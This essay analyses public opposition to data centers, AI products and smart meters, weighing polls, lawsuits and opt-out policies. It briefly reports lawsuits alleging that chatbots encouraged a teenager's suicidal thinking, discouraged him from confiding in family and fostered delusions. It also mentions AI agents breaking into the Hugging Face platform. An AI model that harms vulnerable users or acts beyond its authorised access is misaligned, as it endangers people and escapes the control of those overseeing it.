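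Noise is the easiest harm to check, because anyone with a sound meter can measure it. Cooling fans hum day and night, and companies test their backup generators. *The Problem of Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of the industry, lists headaches, stress and disturbed sleep among the effects. Researchers have shown that night-time noise disturbs sleep, but few have studied people living near data centers. The effect on neighbours depends on distance, walls and the type of cooling, all of which a council can regulate before it grants a permit.

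Air pollution varies even more between sites. A data center that runs on grid power and uses diesel generators only during tests and blackouts emits little locally. In northern Virginia, which has hundreds of data centers, the audit commission estimated that their generators emit about 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Some companies burn gas on site because the grid cannot supply them fast enough. AI Now reports that one supercomputer facility ran 35 gas turbines without pollution controls or adequate permits. Worry about the health effects of turbines running all day near homes is well founded, unlike the fear of 5G masts.

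Fears about radiation have carried over from smart meters and 5G. Residents bring up electromagnetic radiation at meetings, according to Civic IQ, which sells data on local government. This is the weakest of the health claims, because a data center does not need to broadcast to the neighbourhood as a mast does, and the fields around its electrical equipment weaken quickly with distance.

The story opponents repeat most often, about nitrate pollution in Morrow County, Oregon, exaggerates a real hazard. Nitrate has polluted the county's groundwater for decades, and the state flagged the problem in 1990, before Amazon opened a data center there in 2011. Farms, food processors, the port and the data centers all contributed. The data centers' cooling concentrates nitrate already in the water. In March 2026 Amazon, one of 17 defendants, agreed to pay $20.5 million without admitting guilt. Residents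 fear that the nitrate has caused cancers and miscarriages, but nobody has published an official health study.

Adhikari followed the story through council meetings in other states. A speaker in Arlington, Washington, got the well tests right but left out the other 16 defendants. Someone in Sedgwick County, Kansas, said the nitrate had "actually caused rare cancers and miscarriages." By the time the story reached a Michigan legislative committee, the claim was that Amazon's data center had caused a 46 percent increase in rare cancers, a figure Adhikari could not find in any reporting. In Hermiston, next to Morrow County, councillors were discussing a public safety fee for Amazon and did not mention cancer. GatherGov, which published the analysis, sells data on council meetings, but the article links to a recording of each meeting.

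Officials who respond only to the 46 percent claim will win that argument but leave the nitrate unexplained. A better response would address both, include the local water test results, and name whoever is responsible for the next tests.

### Bills, leverage, AI or China

Commentators disagree about what drives the opposition. Andy Masley, a writer who argues that critics exaggerate AI's water use, attributes the opposition to bills and noise. When Gallup asked opponents why they objected, half mentioned the resources that data centers use, and about a fifth each mentioned quality of life and costs such as higher utility bills. Only 21 percent of the comments in the American Sentiment database mentioned AI.

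The figure for AI may be too low, because speakers at a hearing have reason to choose objections that a zoning board can act on, much as opponents of masts talked about the view. But Gallup's survey respondents had no board to persuade and gave mostly the same reasons, which supports Masley's explanation. The Virginia experiment, however, suggests that views of the industry shape how people see its data centers, and people who distrust AI companies may be quicker to believe the worst about their water use.

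Personal dislike of AI tools explains little of the opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 64 percent of people who don't use AI opposed local data centers, as did 60 percent of light users and 60 percent of heavy users.

Kiran Garimella, who studies social media and politics, emphasizes the leverage that data centers give people over technology firms. Ordinary people have almost no say over what those companies build or sell, but a data center needs land, water and a permit, which a county board can withhold. A desire for this leverage would explain why people far from any project care so much, and why 256 counties passed restrictions with no project on record, but so would simple caution. A clearer test would be whether opponents drop their objections when a company makes a concession unrelated to the site, such as changing its products.

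In an Economist/YouGov poll in late August, 51 percent of Americans said new data centers were bad for the country and 20 percent said they were good. Selfishness is therefore a poor explanation for the opposition. Gallup describes a "not in my backyard" attitude, but a NIMBY objector would want the data center built somewhere else.

Party politics accounts for some of the intensity. In Gallup's survey, 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, against 39 percent of Republicans. Long and Blaeser (2026) report in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that the gap had widened over six months. Hess expected a similar pattern with smart meters, where the party out of power took up the issue. President Trump has strongly supported data centers. But 29 of the 38 places on Miklian's ballot list for which he had presidential results voted Republican in 2024,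 and the restrictive side won in all of them.

Trump has blamed people who serve a foreign rival, writing on September 14 of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that made only China happy. China competes with the United States in AI, so it would have a motive to encourage the opposition, and foreign governments have used fake accounts to inflame other American disputes. Proving Chinese involvement here would take evidence of payments, accounts or instructions. That evidence would also have to explain a median vote of 77 percent in 39 places and the thousands of people who spoke at their own councils. Even proof of Chinese involvement would not show that a complaint about a county's water supply was false.

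## Opposition to AI in products, workplaces and public services

AI can be added to a word processor, a workplace or a benefits system without a building permit, so the people affected can't petition a planning board as a data center's neighbours can. Some can turn the feature off or switch to another provider. The rest have to complain, sue or find a politician who will take up the issue.

### Word processors, language lessons and Medicare claims

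In late 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Australian home subscriptions for Word, Excel and its other office programs, and raised the yearly price of the one-person plan from 109 to 159 Australian dollars. According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, Microsoft told customers on automatic renewal that they could pay the new price or cancel, but did not mention a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. Customers saw that plan only after they had begun to cancel. The commission sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million people. Ten days later Microsoft apologized and offered refunds to customers who moved to the Classic plan.

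So people could refuse Copilot, but few could have known it. Microsoft backed down on the price and the concealment but kept Copilot in the standard plan. Many of the customers may not have objected to AI itself.

Refusing AI is harder for employees than for customers, who can stop using a product without risking a poor performance review. In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, head of the language-learning company Duolingo, told staff in a memo that it would become "AI-first". Duolingo would gradually stop giving contractors work that AI could do, consider AI use in hiring and performance reviews, and let a team hire only if it could not automate more of its work. He published the memo, and some users deleted the app in protest. In May he wrote that he did not see AI as replacing employees and that Duolingo was still hiring at the same pace, but he did not withdraw the policy.

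In a survey described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 31 percent of employed Americans said their job required them to use AI. Some of them surely mind this no more than having to use email. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that some employers track how much text each worker runs through AI systems and penalize those who do not use up their quota. Such quotas are a better measure of obedience than of useful work.

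Public bodies have the most power to impose AI, because people cannot take a benefit claim to a competitor. In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a pilot in six states. Private companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments, including knee surgery for arthritis, are justified, and earn a share of the money that refusals save. A doctor can skip advance approval, but a company then reviews the claim after treatment. The patient cannot decline the check. Members of Congress from both parties tried to stop the pilot in 2025, but Medicare went ahead.

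Medicare promised that a clinician would make every final decision to refuse payment, which is roughly what the public asks for. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found broad willingness to let AI do medical and administrative tasks under human review. Of the tasks listed, the fewest people would accept AI for deciding insurance claims, with or without a human check. A clinician's approval addresses part of that worry, but not the complaint that the companies profit from refusals, which would be just as strong without AI.

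Disputes with public bodies can also last many years. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. When people whose budgets had fallen asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. They argued that Idaho had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won an agreement to replace the formula. In 2026, fourteen years into the dispute, Idaho had still not finished replacing it.

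### Creative work as training data

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music, learn from enormous collections of existing work, much of it under copyright. Copying such work normally requires the owner's permission, which amounts to an opt-in. In December 2024 the British government proposed to reverse that default. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists the four options it put to the public:

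- leave the law as it was
- require a licence in every case
- let AI developers copy works freely for data mining
- let them copy works unless the owner had opted out, with rules on transparency

The UK government preferred a copyright exemption for AI that rights holders could opt out of. Writers and musicians, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, campaigned against it, objecting that each of them would have to find and use the opt-out while the companies would need to do nothing. Of more than 10,000 people who answered the consultation, 3 percent backed the government's preference, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Like speakers at council hearings, people who answer a consultation are not a fair sample of the public, but the result left ministers with almost no visible support for their plan.

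The dispute then moved to Parliament, where the two houses sent a data bill back and forth. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) reports that they settled it when the government agreed to publish an economic assessment of all four options, and a fuller report, by March 18, 2026. That day the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option". The House of Lords had obstructed a default that ministers favoured, much as the Dutch Senate did with compulsory smart meters.

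Creators stopped the proposal but did not get the licensing rule that most of them wanted. In October the chair of the Commons culture committee wrote to the minister in *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026) that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended, and asked which department was now responsible for the subject. Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the works they train on, and had gathered 10,463 signatures. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice.

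The same argument has since reached Australia, where IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported a leaked opt-out plan. The Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) reports that all 23 of its British member organizations urged Australia not to adopt such a plan.

American creators have mostly gone to court instead. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Pi and colleagues treat the settlement as a case of successful contestation, because copyright law gave the authors a forum that could enforce its rulings. The victory was narrow, though, because the judge had already ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was lawful, so the money was for the piracy and not for training without consent.

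### What the surveys measure

The longest-running measure of American attitudes to AI is a question that Pew Research Center, a polling organization, has asked since 2021. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the wording, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the trend. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) report two larger Pew surveys on trust and control. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in business.

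| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026; 3,488 adults | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23, 2026; 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% little or none |
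| Gottfried and colleagues | The same | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% little or none |
| Gallup | 2026; national sample of adults | How much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |
| Kennedy and colleagues | June 9–15, 2025; 5,023 adults | Whether people want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 61% yes, 17% comfortable as they are, 21% unsure |
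| Rutgers University | July 5–August 1, 2026; 5,154 adults | Whether AI may decide alone on hiring, loans, college places, parole or priority for treatment | Under 10% yes |

Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, so its figures deserve the most weight. The Rutgers researchers used an online panel that people join by choice, so their results probably overstate how many people use AI, even after being adjusted to match the population.

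The share of people telling Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 to 52 percent between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. On that measure, concern grew before Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) described a growing backlash. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

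Hostility to AI has recently spread among young adults and become more intense. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who say AI does more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 percent in a year. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

Party affiliation also matters, but it mostly affects whom people distrust. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. Majorities in both parties still favour strict regulation, with 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans supporting it in the Rutgers survey.

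American opinion on AI is also not typical of the world. In 2025 Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Worry about jobs is more widely shared. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries.

### Why people use what they distrust

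Use of AI has grown while trust in it has stayed low. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. In the same month YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent had used AI and 58 percent trusted it little or not at all, so many people must belong to both groups. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users said AI worried them.

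Part of the explanation is that people distinguish between tools they operate and systems that judge them. They can ignore a chatbot's bad recipe but not the rejection of their job application. In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 73 percent would let AI help them with daily tasks, though only 13 percent would let it help a lot. In the Rutgers survey, 34 percent would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final one. These preferences about who makes the final decision are fairly consistent.

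People can also find AI useful themselves and still expect it to harm society. In Pew's February survey, 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said they hurt it. Yet 40 percent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 31 percent who expected it to be bad for them personally. Phone owners who campaign against masts have a similar outlook.

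Finally, some people use AI without much choice. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and most of them presumably never asked for one. Workers who must use AI also count as users. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". An AI company that cites its user numbers as proof of public consent is including people who use AI because it is convenient or expected of them.

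### Chatbots and vulnerable users

The main health fear about AI products is that long conversations with a chatbot harm people who are very young, lonely or mentally ill. Courts and researchers have addressed different parts of this question.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexualized relationship. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Luccioni and LaCroix describe a growing number of further suits alleging that ChatGPT fostered severe delusions and contributed to suicides and killings.

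The early cases produced no verdict on these allegations. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage. The company later stopped minors from holding open-ended chats. Pi and colleagues point out that it did so under pressure from the press and regulators, before any family's case had ended. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several of the suits, so no jury decided what had caused the deaths. Chat transcripts alone cannot show what a teenager would have done without the chatbot.

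Researchers have measured how many chatbot users are in distress better than they have measured whether chatbots cause harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. About 5 percent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any product this popular would have many users in crisis. OpenAI's estimate does not measure whether the conversations helped or harmed them.

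In an experiment by Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But the researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, not to different amounts of use, so lonely people may have used it more.

Chatbots can help, too. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth (2025) tested their own therapy chatbot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, those who used it had improved more than those on a waiting list. Staff watched the conversations and could step in, whereas most people use chatbots without such supervision. In Pew's February survey, 10 percent of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship.

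The fear that conversations with AI can harm vulnerable people is better founded than the fear of phone masts. It is plausible that a harmful conversation could lead to harm, and families have produced records of such conversations. Nobody yet knows how often they change what a vulnerable person does, but companies offering reassurance and campaigners issuing warnings both tend to assume an answer.

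### Panic or accountability

Two papers from 2026 interpret the resistance very differently. Luccioni and LaCroix, writing in November, see much of it as a moral panic, which sociologists define as public alarm far out of proportion to the actual harm. They start from the word "AI", which covers chatbots, weather models, face recognition and imagined future machines, so people can attach quite different worries to it.

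Luccioni and LaCroix write that classic moral panics begin when authorities and newspapers turn on a powerless group. With AI, the loudest alarm comes from the people selling it. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could destroy civilization, he also advertises how powerful it is, which attracts investors. He may also win rules that only large companies can afford to follow. They argue that protesters who treat AI as one menacing creature therefore help the companies and draw attention away from water, wages and the ownership of data. They still call the underlying anxieties genuine and justified.

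Some evidence suggests that people misunderstand AI. Graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, called for burning data centers, although Mila is not a data center. In a Rutgers study, people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48 percent, and daily users did hardly better.

But the paper has no data on whether the companies' warnings changed anyone's mind. The jump in concern that Pew measured between 2022 and 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with the first widely reported warnings from AI executives, and the polls cannot separate the effects of the two. Axios also found that executives at several leading AI companies were surprised that the public disliked AI. This does not suggest a deliberate campaign of fear, although the warnings may have been a sales pitch that had an unintended effect.

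The charge of disproportion is the paper's weakest part. Most of its examples are real harms, such as lost work and pollution from gas turbines. It treats loss of control over AI as speculation, yet it also discusses how OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" AI excused a company's security failures, but the agents' behaviour can be alarming even if the company was at fault.

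People's views of AI vary with its use. In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 74 percent wanted AI to have at least a small role in weather forecasting and 70 percent in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but 73 percent wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith.

Pi and colleagues interpret the resistance as a demand that someone be accountable for explaining a decision and correcting it. They studied 43 disputes and classified how the institutions responded. Some denied responsibility, as Air Canada did when it argued that its chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information, was a separate legal entity. Others denied or played down the harm, or, like Idaho, kept the workings of their systems secret. Challengers did best when the harm was immediate, the responsible body was obvious and an alternative was easy to adopt. All three conditions held in 2020, when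 British students forced the government within days to drop an algorithm that had set their exam grades. Challenges to a company's central business mostly failed.

The study included a dispute only if identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable institution, and left out manifestos and general online anger. A sample chosen that way will consist of demands for accountability, so it cannot show how much of the wider hostility is also about accountability.

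A better test is whether a specific remedy would satisfy the people who object. Microsoft's customers could take a refund and return to the old plan. Phelan's petition asks for disclosure and fair payment, and says it "isn't about rejecting technology". The Idaho plaintiffs wanted an explanation and a fair appeal. Polling also shows support for disclosure, with 76 percent in the Rutgers survey wanting employers to say when AI evaluates workers or applicants. On this evidence, a demand for accountability explains organized opposition to AI products better than panic does. The confusion that Luccioni and LaCroix describe is more visible in slogans and the general mood.

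For some opponents, no remedy of this kind would be enough. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study of visual artists in which 85 percent refused to use generative AI at all. A label or licence fee might satisfy some of these artists, but those who think the tool should not exist are closer in their views to the voters who chose outright bans on data centers.

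## Giving people the right to refuse

Some people would stop opposing a technology if they could keep it out of their own homes. Smart meters are the best test of this because they are the easiest of the three technologies to refuse. The Dutch government proposed punishing refusal in 2008, parliament made refusal a right in 2011, and a new law removed most of that right in 2026.

### From a crime to a right

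The two bills that the Dutch parliament debated in 2008 made refusing a smart meter an economic offence, punishable by a fine of up to 17,000 euros or up to six months in prison. The meter would send electricity readings every 15 minutes and gas readings every hour to the grid operator, the regional company that runs the wires and pipes. After the Dutch data protection authority objected, the minister agreed that energy suppliers could see these detailed readings only with the customer's consent. Suppliers would still get a daily reading without consent. The lower house passed the bills in July 2008 with little further debate about privacy.

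The Dutch consumers' union was not satisfied and commissioned a study from Cuijpers and Koops, who therefore took part in the dispute they later described. They tested the bills against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with these only if the interference has a legal basis, pursues one of the aims listed in the article, and is "necessary in a democratic society". To meet the last condition, the government must show a pressing social need, choose the least intrusive way of meeting it, and keep the intrusion in proportion to the benefit.

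Cuijpers and Koops concluded in October 2008 that the bills' compulsory meters and compulsory daily readings would violate Article 8, because the government had not shown they were necessary. The main purpose of the European directive was to save energy, and a display inside the house could show people their consumption without any reading leaving the building. The meters would probably make the energy companies more efficient, but Cuijpers and Koops did not think that was a pressing social need. The government also wanted to cut off customers remotely, partly to deal with fraud, but had offered little evidence of how common fraud was. No court ever ruled on this, and the government might have won with better evidence, since Article 8 lists a country's economic well-being among the legitimate aims.

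The minister told the Senate that she would handle refusals "in a practical way", but she did not rule out prosecutions. What alarmed the senators most was that the meters were compulsory and that refusing one could mean prison. The Dutch Senate cannot amend a bill, so on April 7, 2009 it withheld its approval until the government agreed to introduce changes. Parliament passed the revised law in February 2011, and it gave each household four choices:

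- keep the old meter
- take a smart meter and have remote reading switched off
- take a smart meter that the grid operator reads for the annual bill, for a usage statement every two months, and when the household moves or changes supplier
- agree to more frequent readings, and withdraw that agreement at any time

The meter itself was therefore opt-out, while detailed readings were opt-in. This gives the stronger protection to the more sensitive data, since readings every fifteen minutes reveal a lot about a household and readings every two months reveal very little.

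The four choices did not cover the remote switch. A notice in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2014), argued that customers should be able to decline the switch and keep the meter's other functions. The rules then allowed meters whose functions could only be turned off together. A customer with such a meter who worried about a hacker cutting the power would have had to give up the usage statements to disable the switch. The government settled the matter that year by no longer requiring a switch in new meters.

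### Counting the refusals

During an initial trial period, Dutch grid operators installed smart meters at nearly 600,000 addresses between January 2012 and December 2013, according to the economy minister's letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Voorzienings- en leveringszekerheid energie* (2014). Customers refused 1.7 percent of the meters and had remote reading switched off in another 0.6 percent.

The minister had promised parliament that he would find out whether it would be cheaper to abolish the right to refuse a smart meter and let people only switch off remote reading. The consultancy DNV KEMA calculated that this would leave the programme 29 million euros worse off if 2 percent of customers refused. Operators would pay to install meters for people who would then switch off remote reading, which would eliminate most of the expected savings. They would still need a system for old meters, because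 some people are never at home when the engineer calls. The minister kept the right to refuse. The calculation assumed that everyone who would have refused a meter would also switch off remote reading, which may not be true of people who only wanted to avoid an appointment.

The large-scale rollout began in January 2015, and by 2017 the refusal rate looked much higher. The official monitoring report *Marktbarometer Aanbieding Slimme Meters* (de Lange, 2018) gives the results of a survey of 2,116 people who had recently been offered a meter. Of these, 11 percent had refused it, and 2 percent had accepted it and then had it switched off.

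The meters also had bad publicity that year. In March 2017 Frank Leferink and colleagues at the University of Twente reported that five of nine electronic meters had overstated consumption in laboratory tests when supplying equipment such as dimmed energy-saving lamps. One overstated it by as much as 582 percent. The grid operators replied that such conditions were rare in real homes. The complaint was the same as in Bakersfield, but this time independent researchers had produced faulty readings. In the survey, 27 percent of refusers chose negative media reports as a reason for refusing, more than chose any other reason.

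The refusal rates of 1.7 and 11 percent were measured in different ways, so the gap between them does not show that the reports raised refusals. The 1.7 percent is the operators' count from a period when many of the meters went into new or renovated houses, or to people who had asked for one. The 11 percent comes from a survey panel in which one in five of those invited replied. Acceptance in the same survey was already 89 percent in 2016, before the Twente tests, and was 88 percent in 2017. De Lange says that the publicity affected acceptance, but a change of one point in a survey this size could easily be chance.

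The survey's figures on motives are not much more reliable. Privacy fell from 20 percent of the reasons given in 2016 to 8 percent in 2017, and drawbacks for owners of solar panels fell from 17 to 6 percent. But the questionnaire first offered "negative reports in the media" as an answer in 2017. Some people who would have ticked "privacy" a year earlier probably ticked the new box, since negative media reports can be about privacy too.

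### The Netherlands makes replacement compulsory

On January 1, 2026 a new Energy Act came into force, and households can no longer keep an old meter. Netbeheer Nederland, the Dutch grid operators' association, says this is because a meter must separately record the electricity a household takes from the grid and the electricity it sends back. An old dial meter cannot do this. Its dial turns backwards when solar panels produce more than the house is using, so the owner pays only for the difference. This gives some owners a financial reason to refuse a new meter, unrelated to privacy.

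RDI, the inspectorate that enforces the rule, describes the procedure in *Vervanging oude energiemeter* (2026). The grid operator writes to each household when it reaches the neighbourhood, during 2026 or 2027. A household that makes an appointment within six weeks gets the new meter free. Otherwise the operator reports the household to the inspectorate, which sends reminders and can then order it to comply or pay a penalty. The penalty is 100 euros each time an inspector finds that nothing has changed, at three-week intervals, up to 300 euros. For a household with solar panels it is 550 euros each time, up to 1,650. Even after a household has paid, the inspectorate can issue a new, higher order. The inspectorate based the amounts on what a household currently gains by delaying, which is why solar owners pay more.

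Nobody knows yet how many people will refuse a digital meter. Hart van Nederland's *Weigeraars digitale energiemeter riskeren dwangsom van 1.650 euro* (2026) put the number at about half a million households with solar panels. That looks too high, because other reporting gives the same figure for all the dial meters still in use. Many of those households had also not yet received a letter with the offer, so they could not have refused it.

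News reports also blurred what the law requires. In a written answer of February 3, 2026, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van den Berg (JA21)* (2026), the climate minister told a member of parliament that customers can no longer refuse to have an old meter replaced, but that those who object to remote reading can ask the operator to switch off the smart meter's communication function or choose a "digital meter". Both count consumption and feed-in separately, and the customer sends in the readings. The inspectorate's page describes the same choice, and the detailed rules in Staatscourant (2025) still provide for meters with no communication function and for meters with the function switched off. Yet the headline of NL Times' *Dutch households refusing smart meters face fines up to €1,650* (2026) suggests that every household must have a smart meter, and Jacobs, in *Dutch households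 that fail to switch to smart energy meters face fines*, states this outright.

A Dutch household can still decline remote reading, which was the main privacy problem in 2008, but it can no longer decline the meter itself. The new compromise leaves less room for refusal than the old one, but it is fairly well aimed, because people must accept the separate counting that the grid needs and can refuse the remote reading that it can do without. The reason for compulsion is much weaker for a household without solar panels, which sends nothing back to the grid and faces the penalty anyway. Refusing a meter to protect one's privacy also has a privacy drawback, because grid operators must pass the personal details of households without a suitable meter to the inspectorate, according to the minister's note published with the advice of the Raad van State (2025), the government's advisory council.

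Declining remote reading may also gradually become more expensive, without being forbidden. A government bill now before the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, would require anyone who shares energy with neighbours, or signs a contract that rewards them for changing their consumption when the grid needs it, to have a meter whose communication function is in use. There is a good technical reason for this, since an operator cannot credit a household for using less at six o'clock without knowing how much it used then. Liander's earlier letter to people without a new meter, *New energy meters still available free of charge*, warned that they would eventually lose cheaper night rates.

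Cuijpers and Koops warned in 2012 that if too few people accepted a meter to reach the European target of 80 percent, the government might put pressure on the rest. The pressure came fourteen years later, though the grid operators' stated reason is solar power, not the target. Households that refused a meter in 2012, as parliament allowed, have now learned that this right was temporary, which nobody had mentioned. Opponents of a later technology could reasonably ask whether an opt-out is permanent.

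### California and other American states

California, by contrast, added its opt-out when its rollout was already well advanced. In March 2011 the state's utilities commission told PG&E to propose a way for customers to avoid the wireless meter. In February 2012 it allowed residential customers to have an analogue meter for any reason or none, so it did not have to judge anyone's health. Customers paid $75 at the start and $10 a month, or $10 and then $5 a month if they had low incomes. In 2014 the commission limited the monthly charge to three years, which capped the total at $435, or $190 for low-income customers.

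About 92,000 PG&E customers had asked the company to delay installing their meters. Once the fees were in place, about 15,000 left the programme, which is 16 percent of those who had asked for a delay and about 0.3 percent of PG&E's roughly five million electricity accounts.

PG&E could argue that the fall from 92,000 to 15,000 shows most worried customers were not very worried, while opponents could argue that the fee deterred them. Both explanations probably hold for some people, and others may have been reassured by the 2010 audit or never opened the letter. Customers who did nothing were due to get a smart meter, so the 15,000 includes only people who were willing both to pay and to act.

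| Place | What a refusing household got | Charge | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2012–2013 | Old meter, or a smart one with remote reading off | None | 1.7% refused, 0.6% switched off (operators' count) |
| Netherlands, 2017 | The same | None | 11% refused, 2% switched off (survey) |
| California (PG&E), from 2012 | Analogue meter | $75, then $10 a month | About 0.3% of accounts |
| Maine (Central Maine Power), from 2011 | Old meter, or a smart one with the transmitter off | $40, then $12 a month for the old meter; less for the other | A little over 1% |
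| Vermont, from 2012 | Old meter | None, by law | Roughly 4% |

Of the nearby states of Maine and Vermont, more people refused in the one where refusal was free. This is consistent with fees putting people off, but the states also differ in their utilities, how bitter the dispute had become and how the companies explained the choice. The evidence is stronger that few people refused anywhere, even where it cost nothing.

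Some American states went further, either requiring consent or allowing no refusal. New Hampshire adopted an opt-in in 2012, with a law requiring the owner's written consent before a utility installs a meter that can communicate with household appliances. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that state law requires utilities to give every customer a smart meter, with no right to opt out. The customers in that case, who feared the meters' radio waves, had spent years in litigation, a burden of having no opt-out that isn't recorded in a utility's accounts.

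### Britain's voluntary rollout

In Britain, energy suppliers install smart meters, and households may refuse them. The government set deadlines for suppliers, not households. It moved the first deadline from 2019 to 2020 and then to 2024, and later replaced it with yearly targets that ran to the end of 2025. At the end of 2024, about two-thirds of the meters in Great Britain were smart, far below the coverage the government had planned. Critics often cite this shortfall as an example of what happens when a rollout is voluntary.

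Refusal was only one cause of the British shortfall. British energy suppliers install the meters and households choose their supplier, so several companies may each have a few customers to visit in one street, while a Dutch grid operator can do the whole street in a week. Many early British meters lost their smart functions when the customer changed supplier, and the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported in 2023 that about 3 million smart meters were not working properly. The pandemic also halted most installations for months, and the industry was short of installers. A Dutch-style rollout with the same right to refuse might well have reached many more homes, so the British shortfall is weak evidence against that right.

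Suppliers had a strong reason to press reluctant customers because the regulator could penalize them for missing the installation targets. Six suppliers paid £10.8 million in 2023 for missing theirs. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice reported complaints about aggressive selling, including from people who said suppliers had led them to believe the meter was compulsory. A right to refuse protects customers less when companies lose money if people use it.

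British customers who refused a smart meter because of its remote switch also had a good reason. Suppliers could use the meter to move a household that was behind on its bills to prepayment without a visit, so that the supply stopped when the credit ran out. In February 2023, after an outcry over forced prepayment meters, the regulator asked suppliers to stop doing this temporarily.

### Is an opt-out worth having?

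The case for an opt-out is that it costs little and removes the most damaging grievance, which is compulsion. The best evidence on cost is the Dutch calculation, which favoured allowing refusal at a time when few people refused. An opt-out also deprives opponents of one of their most useful groups of allies, customers who do not share their fears but dislike being compelled. The Dutch Senate did not object to smart meters as such, but it rejected the bills and passed them only once refusal was legal. British Columbia's utility, by contrast, offered no choice until its rollout was nearly complete, and met some of the strongest opposition in North America.

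Engineers and regulators reasonably reply that refusals cost money. PG&E's electricity meters pass each other's readings along by radio, so a cluster of refusals can leave a gap that the company must fill with extra equipment. A few thousand scattered refusals do little harm, but refusals tend to cluster because neighbours talk and campaigners go door to door. A meter reader who once walked down a street may now have to drive ten miles between two houses. If the refusers don't cover these costs, other customers have to.

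This argument for fees is sound as accounting, but the customer sees a company charging her to keep a meter that worked, when she has not asked for anything new. The fee is also hardest on people with little money, and California's discount for low-income customers reduced this problem without removing it. Hess noted that opponents in Maine who had won the right to refuse went on to campaign against the fee. If at most about 4 percent of customers refuse when refusal is free, spreading the cost over all customers would add very little to each bill and spare the regulator that second campaign. Dutch experience in 2017 suggests that the share can be higher, and at 11 percent the added cost would need to be recalculated.

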